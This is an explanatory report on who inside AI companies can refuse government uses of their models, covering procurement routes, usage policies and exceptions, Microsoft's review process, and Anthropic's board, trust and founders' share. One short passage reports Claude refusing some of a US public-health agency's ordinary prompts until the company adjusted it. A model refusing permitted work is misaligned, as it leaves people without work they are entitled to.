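# Who inside an AI company can refuse a government use of its models, and whether anyone has

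## What it means for an AI company to refuse a government customer

Governments buy AI models from private companies for office work, intelligence, policing and war. The best known are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. These programs are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out tasks on their own. A company can refuse to sell its model to a government, or it can sell the model but forbid particular uses, such as translating intercepted communications or selecting targets.

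Such restrictions predate AI. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman writes that contractors limit the government's use of their products all the time. The practice became a public controversy in early 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows.

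When an AI company refuses a government customer, someone inside the company makes that decision and someone else may be able to reverse it, though news reports usually attribute the refusal to the company. Refusal authority is the recognised power of a person or body inside a company to stop a sale or a use, even when others in the company want it to go ahead.

### How a government obtains a model

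The simplest way for a government agency to get a model is a direct agreement with its maker. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. These were other transaction agreements, a flexible kind of US government contract used for prototypes, with terms largely set by negotiation. When an agency instead buys a model as an ordinary commercial product, it starts from the vendor's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may not do with the model, and has to bargain for anything wider. Agencies can also order under master agreements already negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. An agency that does so inherits the master agreement's terms and, as Washington Technology explains, generally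 cannot override a usage policy included in it.

On the second route, a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft hosts the model in data centres that the government has already approved for sensitive work. Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure cloud could offer OpenAI's models at every US classification level. *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026) reported a similar arrangement with Amazon for classified and unclassified work. The maker's rules may still apply, because models from other companies on Amazon's service can carry the seller's own licence terms (AWS, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*). Amazon's government cloud also offers open-weight models, whose makers have little left to withhold because they have published the trained parameters for anyone to download. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on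 Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists several from OpenAI and Nvidia.

The third route is through another contractor's product. Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, announced with Anthropic and Amazon in November 2024 that its AI platform would include Claude. According to the release on Business Wire, the service would run in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud-security rating for secret information. Few companies hold that accreditation, and Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that software contractors need it for high-security work. A model maker without the accreditation can reach secret networks through a company that has it.

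The drawback of this route is distance from the customer. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) writes that when a model is inside an integrator's platform, the rights and restrictions may be spread across several contracts at different layers, so the maker's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how soldiers or analysts use the model. Her example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military platform. The Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets through it in the 2026 campaign in Iran.

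The government can get the same model by all three routes at once, so refusing on one route does not necessarily close the others. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon while Claude also ran inside Maven. In mid-2026, when the Pentagon was already replacing Claude, AWS was advertising a new version of the model in its government cloud, which also serves civilian agencies and private firms.

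Government agencies sometimes acquire a model without asking for one. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot that the vendor had added to it. In a purchase like that, the company behind the underlying model may never receive a request that it could refuse.

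### Five points at which a company can say no

A company can refuse before a contract exists, while it runs or when it ends. The examples in the table are invented.

| Point of refusal | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Declining to bid | A navy invites offers for a model to steer armed drones, and the company sends none. |
| Negotiating terms | A police force wants a general licence, and the company will sign only if the contract excludes identifying protesters. |
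| Configuring the model | An intelligence service receives a model with filters that block the bulk profiling of citizens. |
| Suspending a live service | A ministry uses a translation model to pick dissidents for arrest, and the company shuts off its access. |
| Not renewing | A border agency's two-year contract runs out, and the company declines to sign another. |

A company that declines to bid loses only the revenue it might have won, and it leaves almost no record. OpenAI may have done this. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it explains that it at first stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Negotiation leaves more of a record, since the two sides exchange drafts, but outsiders tend to learn of a contested clause only when the talks break down in public.

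Configuration works differently from a contract term because it takes effect at the moment of use. A company's safety stack is the set of filters, monitors and model training that limits what its deployed model will do. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety stack in its Pentagon agreement. The agreement also lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use. The published text does not settle the question. Customers bargain over configuration too. The Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records described by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

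Suspending a live service is the most drastic of the five. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in dispute with the government typically has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Under an other transaction agreement, the supplier can exit on whatever terms the two sides wrote into it. Tillipman notes that in either case termination withdraws the whole technology and comes after the objectionable use has happened. The customer may also have no replacement ready. The Pentagon ordered its own move off Claude at the end of February 2026, and in September an official told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Letting a contract lapse gives the customer time to prepare but allows the disputed use to continue until the end date.

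### The parts of a decision right

In a large company, the right to decide on a contract has at least five parts, which different people can hold: proposing the deal, advising on it, blocking it, overriding a block, and being told about it.

Suppose an interior ministry offers an AI company $30 million a year for a system that would search asylum seekers' phones and score their honesty. The sales team proposes accepting. The head of safety has the model tested, finds the scores unreliable and writes a memo against signing. If company rules make her an adviser, the head of sales can read the memo, disagree and sign without breaking any rule. If the rules make her a blocker, the contract needs her signature, and she can stop the deal by withholding it unless the chief executive overrides her.

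Even with the same opinion and evidence, an adviser who objects to a deal leaves it to go ahead unless someone else acts, while someone with the power to block it stops it until a more senior person takes responsibility for reviving it. The strength of that power depends on the terms of the override. If the chief executive can lift a block with a phone call, the block only delays the deal briefly. A chief executive who must give written reasons and inform the board before the signing will probably override blocks less often, and the board will have a chance to object.

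From outside, an adviser whom managers always follow looks the same as someone with the power to block a deal. The difference shows only when a superior wants the deal and the person below does not, so evidence of authority to refuse has to come from such disagreements or from rules that settle them in advance.

The usual actors each have a natural place in this scheme, though companies differ and job titles are a poor guide:

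- Sales and public-sector teams bring in the request and speak for the customer.
- Product leads choose which version of the model the customer gets, and so have a hand in configuration.
- Policy and legal staff write the usage policy, interpret it and draft any usage-policy exception, a written permission for a chosen customer to do something the general policy forbids.
- Safety teams test what the model does and how it fails, and their findings may carry the force of advice or of a block.
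- The chief executive can normally override everyone below.
- The board appoints the chief executive and can set limits on the job, but may hear of an individual contract late or never.

Two of these actors appear in court records. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally traded draft contract language with a Pentagon under secretary, and the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, joined him at a meeting with the Secretary of Defense. This shows who spoke for Anthropic, but not whether anyone else at the company could have stopped them from agreeing or refusing.

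### When a refusal counts as exercised

Someone can have the power to refuse a government use without ever using that power. A refusal counts as exercised when someone with the power to say no does so in response to an identifiable government request or use, and a result follows from that refusal.

Because the definition requires a request or use, it excludes general bans that no government has tested. A usage policy that forbids weapons design shows customers what the company intends, but nobody knows whether the ban will hold until an agency with a large budget asks for weapons design. Companies sometimes relax general bans for government customers. The court found that by January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon users of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

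A refusal requires a person who makes the decision, so staff petitions and advisers' memos don't count, however forceful. Neither do refusals by the software alone. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model declined some of its prompts. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to turn the agency away. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, when the company learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

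A warning, a long review that ends in approval, or an unused right to refuse does not count as a refusal. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms, though it does not expect this to happen. This is not evidence that OpenAI has used that power.

A refusal must affect the government's use of the company's own model, for example by leaving a contract unsigned, blocking a use or switching off a service. It doesn't count if the chief executive overrode it or the agency got the same model from a cloud provider. It also doesn't count if the deal collapsed because the agency lost its budget, since the refusal did not cause the outcome. Withholding the company's own product is enough, even if the government achieves its aim another way. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold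 any veto power" over it, and a supplier's refusal is indeed much weaker than a veto, because the customer can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon did so for its GenAI.mil portal, which started with Gemini, added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 and left Claude out, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

These conditions are strict enough that they will exclude some real refusals. OpenAI's early decision to stay out of classified work may well have been a real refusal. But it doesn't meet the conditions on the public record, because the company's statement doesn't identify a request or who made the decision.

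### Why evidence is scarce

Much of the relevant material is classified. GAO had to choose the Pentagon projects for its study of AI purchasing from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026, names eight companies that will supply AI to secret and more highly classified networks. It describes the permitted uses only as "lawful operational use" and gives no contract terms on them.

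Commercial secrecy also limits what the public can learn about these agreements. OpenAI published selected passages of its Pentagon agreement but, Tillipman notes, did not say what kind of contract it had signed. GAO warns that other transaction agreements, the type the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards, risk being less transparent than ordinary contracts. The Intercept obtained the records behind its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) only by suing for them.

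Negotiations that fail early are the hardest to find, because they produce no contract to request or leak. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking for the full terms of the eight agreements. She also asked whether the Pentagon had held talks with any other company that ended without an agreement. Outside researchers are unlikely to know the answer if a senator has to ask.

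Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet, starting with the hope of future sales. Since February 2026 they have also had reason to fear punishment. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which can bar it from government work. A federal judge ruled in August that the government's actions against Anthropic were largely unlawful, but in September the Pentagon still treated the company as a supply chain risk under a second statute, and Anthropic was contesting that in another court. Tillipman argues that such punishment gives companies a strong incentive to accept whatever terms the government demands. A company that objects anyway has good reason to do so silently, by not bidding or by letting a contract lapse. The known cases therefore overrepresent disputes that reached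 the press or the courts, and outsiders can seldom check a company's claim that it turned governments down in private.

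## Published company rules: who reviews a sensitive government request

Private refusals are hard to verify, but anyone can read the rules that AI companies publish for their customers. The companies describe in great detail what a customer may not do, but write much less about who decides when a government asks for more than the rules allow. Five questions show the gaps: who writes the rule, who can grant an exception, who can block a request, who can override the block, and whether the company publishes a count of its refusals.

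The interior ministry imagined earlier wants a system that searches asylum seekers' phones and scores their honesty. Someone at each company would have to read and answer that request, which makes it a useful test of the published rules.

### Anthropic

Anthropic revises its *Usage Policy*, its general rules for customers, every year. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and they draw on misuse the company observed over the past year. For example, government propaganda offices and state media outlets had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts.

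The policy excludes no industry as a customer, so armies and police forces can buy Claude. It restricts uses, and many of the forbidden ones would appeal mainly to governments. Customers may not build or operate software for weapons targeting or fire control, track people without their consent, run predictive policing, or pick out content for a government to censor. They may not let the model suggest whom to arrest, charge or release early. The policy allows Claude to help with some other official decisions under certain conditions. For example, a migration authority may have Claude recommend the outcome of an asylum claim if a qualified person reviews the recommendation with power to change it and the authority tells the applicant that AI was involved. The ministry's honesty scores would probably violate the policy, which forbids rating people's trustworthiness without notifying them or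 getting their consent.

A government can negotiate exceptions to these bans. One clause of the policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's own restrictions and safeguards do enough to reduce the potential harm. The 2026 revision did not change this clause. The same sentence appears in the earlier version, as reproduced in *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. According to ConductAtlas, the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted.

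The criteria for such a contract are on a separate help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. As the page stood in December 2025, the company's evaluation included:

- how suitable the model is for the proposed use;
- the agency's legal authorities;
- how willing the agency is to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

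None of these criteria sets a minimum standard, so the decision depends almost entirely on the judgment of whoever applies them. An agency with weak outside oversight could still qualify if its safeguards were good. An Anthropic employee who opposed the contract could cite the weak oversight as a reason for caution, but couldn't claim that the contract would break a rule.

The same page set firmer limits on what an exception could allow. Its one example of a permitted use was foreign intelligence analysis by "carefully selected government entities". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the 2024 announcement that introduced the exceptions, had given examples of such analysis, such as combating human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to respond. According to the help page, every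 other restriction remained in force, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, domestic surveillance and the design or use of weapons. The 2024 announcement did not mention domestic surveillance in its own examples of the remaining restrictions.

Both documents also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company adds safeguards as its models become more dangerous. In 2024 all of Anthropic's models were at Level 2, so the limit excluded none of them. In May 2025 the company began releasing its most capable models under the stricter Level 3, so on a literal reading the page offered governments no exceptions for those models.

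Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than the help page suggests. A copy of the page from 17 December 2025 is labelled as updated that week, when Amodei was already exchanging emails with the Pentagon about contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the usage policy that applied to the Pentagon in January 2026, which compares with the help page as follows.

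| Subject | Help page, December 2025 | Pentagon policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Foreign intelligence analysis may be allowed | Foreign intelligence analysis and "certain intelligence collection" allowed |
| Cyber operations | Ban on malicious operations remains | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Ban on design or use remains | Lethal autonomous warfare banned |
| Surveillance | Ban on domestic surveillance remains | Mass surveillance of Americans banned |

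The right-hand column is incomplete. Anthropic offered during the negotiations to drop most of the other restrictions in the Pentagon's policy, so that policy may have limited weapons work more than the table suggests. The conflict over cyber operations is harder to resolve. Even if one argues that an attack authorised by a state is not "malicious", Anthropic's general policy forbids exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without its owner's permission, which an adversary would hardly give. The company had also tightened its general rules on hacking shortly before. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the version that took effect on 15 September 2025 added a section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure.

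Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company worked with the Pentagon on modifying its restrictions but always kept two of them, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Somebody at Anthropic therefore approved terms for the Pentagon that went beyond the published limits, and the public learned of them through a lawsuit. The complaint attributes these changes to the company as a whole.

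Neither the usage policy nor the help page identifies a person, committee or job title that grants exceptions. The only team the policy names is the Safeguards Team, which runs the detection and monitoring used to enforce it. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the service, but the policy does not specify whether the Safeguards Team makes that decision or passes its findings to someone more senior. The team's oversight is also more limited on Claude Gov, the version for national security users, where monitoring software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

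These documents do not show whether the head of safeguards could stop an exception that the sales team wanted, or whether Amodei could grant one over that person's objection. The policy contains no procedure for either case, and it does not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

Neither document gives the number of exceptions requested, granted or refused. On 27 February 2026, after Hegseth had announced that he was cutting the company off, Anthropic (2026) said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two remaining bans had "not affected a single government mission to date". If that is right, the bans had shaped what the contracts permitted but had not stopped an operation. However, the company's knowledge was limited because it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

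### OpenAI

OpenAI's terms used to ban "military and warfare" use outright, according to Biddle. In January 2024 the company deleted those words and kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop or use weapons.

The deletion gave more power to whoever reviews requests. Suppose an army asks for help translating its maintenance manuals. Under the old wording, an OpenAI employee could cite the policy to refuse, and a manager who wanted the sale would have to change the policy or ignore it. The new wording allows the request unless someone finds a connection to weapons. An employee who objects for another reason can no longer cite the policy and, without the power to block the request, has to persuade colleagues.

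By 2026 OpenAI had added red lines of its own for national security work. Nate Evans, a company spokesperson, told Biddle that OpenAI does not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. He added that the signed Pentagon agreement contains the same restrictions.

Someone has to interpret these phrases. If a system ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike, whether the system "directs" a weapon depends on how much the officer really decides, and reasonable people at OpenAI could disagree about that. The rule is also open to interpretation for the ministry's honesty scores. If officials treat a low score as one clue among many, the ministry will argue that the decision was not automated.

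Evans did not say in his statement who would settle such a question. He described the tools themselves as refusing uses that cross the red lines, so a refusal would depend on the model and its filters. OpenAI staff set those filters, and if the company controls its safety stack as it says, someone there can presumably block a use by changing the software, without renegotiating the contract.

OpenAI may have a reviewer whom the public doesn't know about. The amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract dated 27 February 2026 has a section on "System Oversight", which is entirely blacked out in the copy Biddle obtained. It could set out who at OpenAI examines disputed uses, or cover only technical monitoring by the Pentagon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed", so anyone who reviewed it before it was signed probably had little time.

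### Google

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* quotes the two that bear directly on government customers: weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms".

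Both pledges were open to interpretation. A program that finds vehicles in drone footage can help to rescue flood victims or to bomb a convoy, and its makers can truthfully say its principal purpose is to recognise objects. A ministry that searches asylum seekers' phones can call the practice internationally accepted because other countries do the same. Whoever applied the principles had to decide how far to look beyond the customer's description of the use.

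Google reviewed sensitive government requests internally at three levels, under a process it described publicly in December 2018. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment of new projects, products and deals. Senior experts from across the company gave specialist advice. A council of senior executives, who are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its principles, decided the hardest cases. Most companies have said less about who decides.

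In February 2025 Google removed both pledges. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, co-wrote the blog post that explained the change and cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision. The revised principles commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not list applications it will never pursue.

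Companies that removed the pledges may still have their reviewers. A council of executives can turn down a weapons contract without a published ban, and it could approve a doubtful one even when the ban existed. But its members can no longer use their most useful argument, that signing would break a public promise. A reviewer who objects to a contract now has to show that it violates a general principle, and the executive who wants the contract can cite a different principle in reply.

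How the review has worked since then is less clear. The Next Web reports that in 2026, when Google was negotiating classified work for the Pentagon, more than 580 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse it. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. People at that level would have little reason to sign if they could block the deal themselves, and they evidently believed Pichai could. This is only indirect evidence, since the signatories may have worked far from the cloud business and its reviewers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who signed, told Bloomberg that the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts.

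### Microsoft

Microsoft has published a description of its internal review process, including numbers. The company's Office of Responsible AI runs the process, called Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, defines the categories of use in the office's rules. "Restricted uses" are subject to specific limits that the office writes and updates. "Sensitive uses" could have a significant impact on individuals or society, and staff have to notify the office of them. "Unsupported uses" are those that the system was not designed or tested for, or that Microsoft recommends customers avoid.

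Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) sets out what makes a use sensitive. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

The word "misuse" broadens the test to include harmful uses that are easy to foresee, so a team cannot avoid review by citing the customer's harmless purpose. The ministry's request would qualify because an honesty score could decide whether a person may stay in the country.

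Microsoft's documents, read together, suggest that the request would then go through roughly these steps:

1. The team that wants to build the system describes it, compares it with the criteria and notifies the Office of Responsible AI.
2. Microsoft's central testing teams may examine it. Their work includes adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make the system fail, and measurement of how often particular harms occur.
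3. The office works with the engineers and the customer team and gives them guidance on how to develop and deploy the system.
4. Before release, product and assessment teams check that the project has identified its risks, measured them and reduced them.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly to oversee the programme. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board, to give it "visibility into progress".

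This account does not cover what happens when the office and the sales team disagree. Microsoft mostly describes the office's work as advice. The office "provides guidance", and Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Sensitive Uses team as offering "hands-on counseling". Microsoft describes the council as overseeing the programme and does not set out a procedure for appealing an individual case to it, though the council would be the obvious place to settle a dispute because it includes both Smith and the vice presidents whose units want the revenue. The board committee's role, as Microsoft describes it, is to be kept informed.

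There is some evidence that the process can end in refusal. In 2023 Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Somebody at Microsoft must have had the power to decline them, but the claim does not establish whether the office made the decision or only recommended it to an executive. It also does not identify a government request, so it cannot be counted as a refusal of one.

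The published figures measure the reviewers' workload. Microsoft says they have processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 per cent of these recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems with some autonomy. Nearly 30 per cent, or about 130 cases, were custom systems for particular customers. Of these custom systems, nearly 21 per cent came from healthcare and the life sciences and 10 per cent from financial services.

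The breakdown does not identify the sectors of the remaining custom systems, which make up roughly two thirds of the total, or about 90 cases. Any systems built for armies, police forces or intelligence agencies would be among them, but the breakdown does not show how many there were, if any. The programme's figures also omit how many of the 1,900 submissions Microsoft approved unchanged, approved with restrictions or declined, so the review could be strict or could approve nearly everything.

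Even a strict review could miss some government uses, because it applies only to what Microsoft itself builds, releases or adapts for a customer. A ministry with its own programmers could rent a standard model on Microsoft's cloud and build the scoring system itself. Microsoft's terms of service would still bind the ministry, but the office might never see a proposal to review.

### Amazon, Meta and xAI

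A government agency that uses Claude on Amazon's cloud must follow both companies' rules, because Anthropic's usage policy also covers customers who come through a cloud provider. Either company could in principle object to a use, but it is unclear who at Amazon would do so.

Meta banned military use in the licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models. In November 2024 it announced an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. The exception covered them as a group, so no Meta employee had to examine each agency's plans.

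xAI, another of the Pentagon's suppliers, did not answer Biddle when he asked about its contract. Whether the company has a reviewer for such work, or leaves the decision to its leadership, is likewise open.

### The companies compared

If a company's published rules don't identify anyone who can block a government request, nobody may have that power, or the company may not have disclosed who does. The difference matters to an employee who wants to stop a deal and to a government that wants to know whose agreement it needs.

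Every company almost certainly has someone who can refuse, because somebody has to sign the contract and can decline to. It is less clear whether anyone else can stop a deal that the chief executive wants. To show that no one else can, an outsider would need a rule that limits every reviewer to giving advice, or reliable testimony from people who have seen the process fail. None of the company rules and descriptions discussed here contains such a rule. Anthropic's policy suggests that someone else does have this authority, since its exceptions depend on a judgment that some person or group has to make. Microsoft's claim to have declined projects suggests the same.

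The table therefore never gives "no such authority exists" as an answer. "None named" means that the company's own rules, or its description of its review, do not name anyone who holds the power. "Open" is a weaker finding, meaning that the evidence above does not answer the question and the company may have answered it elsewhere.

| Company | Who writes the rule | Who grants exceptions | Who can block | Who can override | Public count of refusals |
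|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company; no author named | The company, by its own "judgment"; no holder named | The company can suspend or end access; no holder named | None named | None in the policy or on the help page |
| OpenAI | The company | Open | Open; the company controls its safety stack | Open | Open |
| Google | The company | Open | A three-level review in 2018; open today | A council of senior executives took the hardest cases in 2018; open today | Open |
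| Microsoft | The Office of Responsible AI defines restricted uses | None named | None named; the office reviews and advises | None named; a council led by Smith and Scott oversees the programme | Submissions counted; the programme's figures omit refusals |
| Amazon | The company, alongside the makers of the models it hosts | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Meta | The company, through its model licence | The company, for US national security work in 2024; holder open | Open | Open | Open |
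| xAI | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

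## Charters and filings: what boards, trusts and safety committees can decide

The companies' usage rules rarely name anyone who can block a government contract, but corporate law is clearer about who has final say. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, the board of directors manages a company or supervises the executives who do. The board can therefore overrule the chief executive on almost anything, including a sale to a particular ministry. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but do not normally vote on which customers the company accepts.

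Whether a board would use this power on a single contract depends on who chooses the directors and whether anyone tells them about the contract in time.

### Anthropic's public benefit duty

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to explain to investors who controls it. It did this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

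Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that this status had arguably become prominent in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

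The duty would help a board that wanted to refuse. If the interior ministry offered $30 million a year for its honesty scores, the board could decline for the sake of the asylum seekers, and a shareholder would struggle to show that the directors had to accept. But they could also accept, reasoning that the revenue would pay for safety research. The law requires directors to balance these interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

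Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance, so the asylum seekers could not sue under this rule. In a listed company, shareholders need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Even a shareholder who qualified would probably lose if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake in the decision.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees who hold no equity in Anthropic. It owns one special share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. In October 2026 the trust had four members, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names:

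- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who sits on a panel that advises the US government on national security.

Trustees elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

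When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it described the trust as providing "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's S-1, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They choose directors and advise the board and the company's leaders. Some of that advice may concern government customers. When the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that his background would be invaluable as governments adopted AI more quickly.

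To stop a particular contract, the trustees would first have to find out about it. If the directors then declined to act, the trustees could replace the ones they had appointed, but the new directors would still have to vote against the contract. By then the government could have been using the system for months. The power to replace directors is better suited to changing a company's general policy on government work, or to making directors cautious before they approve a contract.

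In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that the charter in force before the share sale required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The rule might apply if an intelligence agency wanted its own copy of Claude's trained parameters, but it probably would not cover an ordinary contract under which officials use Claude through a cloud service.

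The trust had also used little of its power over the board by the time of the Pentagon dispute. When Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan became a director in April 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. They did not yet have a majority in February, when Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, so they could not have imposed that refusal by themselves.

The trust's majority lasted only until May, when Jay Kreps, who held one of its four seats, resigned. On 7 October loops reported that the seat was still empty. The board was left with three trust-appointed directors and three others: Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei, with Daniela's and Razavi's support, could have signed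 a government contract that all three of the trust's directors opposed.

### The founders' share

The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, kept the same division of power between the trust and the founders.

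Public shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders while the founders agree. Amazon and Google are among the strategic partners whose class of stock carries almost no votes, so ordinary shareholder votes give them little influence over whom Anthropic serves. Amazon's influence would have to come from its position as a supplier and reseller of Claude.

It is harder to work out whether the founders could remove the trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share sale, collected statements that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, had called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. loops found no such override in the charter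 and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the new filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, a chief executive could not remove the trust alone, but could with most of the founders and staff behind him.

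### Who could overrule Amodei on one contract

| Body | Formal power | What it could do about one government contract |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Supervises the chief executive and can dismiss him | Order him to sign it, change it or drop it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Advise against it; replace directors who support it |
| Founders' company | Casts 50.1% of most shareholder votes | Replace directors in the minority of seats that the trust does not fill |
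| Employees | Vote on limited matters | Nothing directly |
| Public shareholders | Share the other 49.9% of most votes | Propose a resolution, which the founders can defeat |

If Amodei accepted the ministry's contract over the objections of his head of safety, only the board could simply order him to withdraw. She might take her case to the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The trust fills both their seats, so they do not owe their places to Amodei. To order a withdrawal, they would still need a majority of the full board, unless the board had given the committee power to decide such matters itself.

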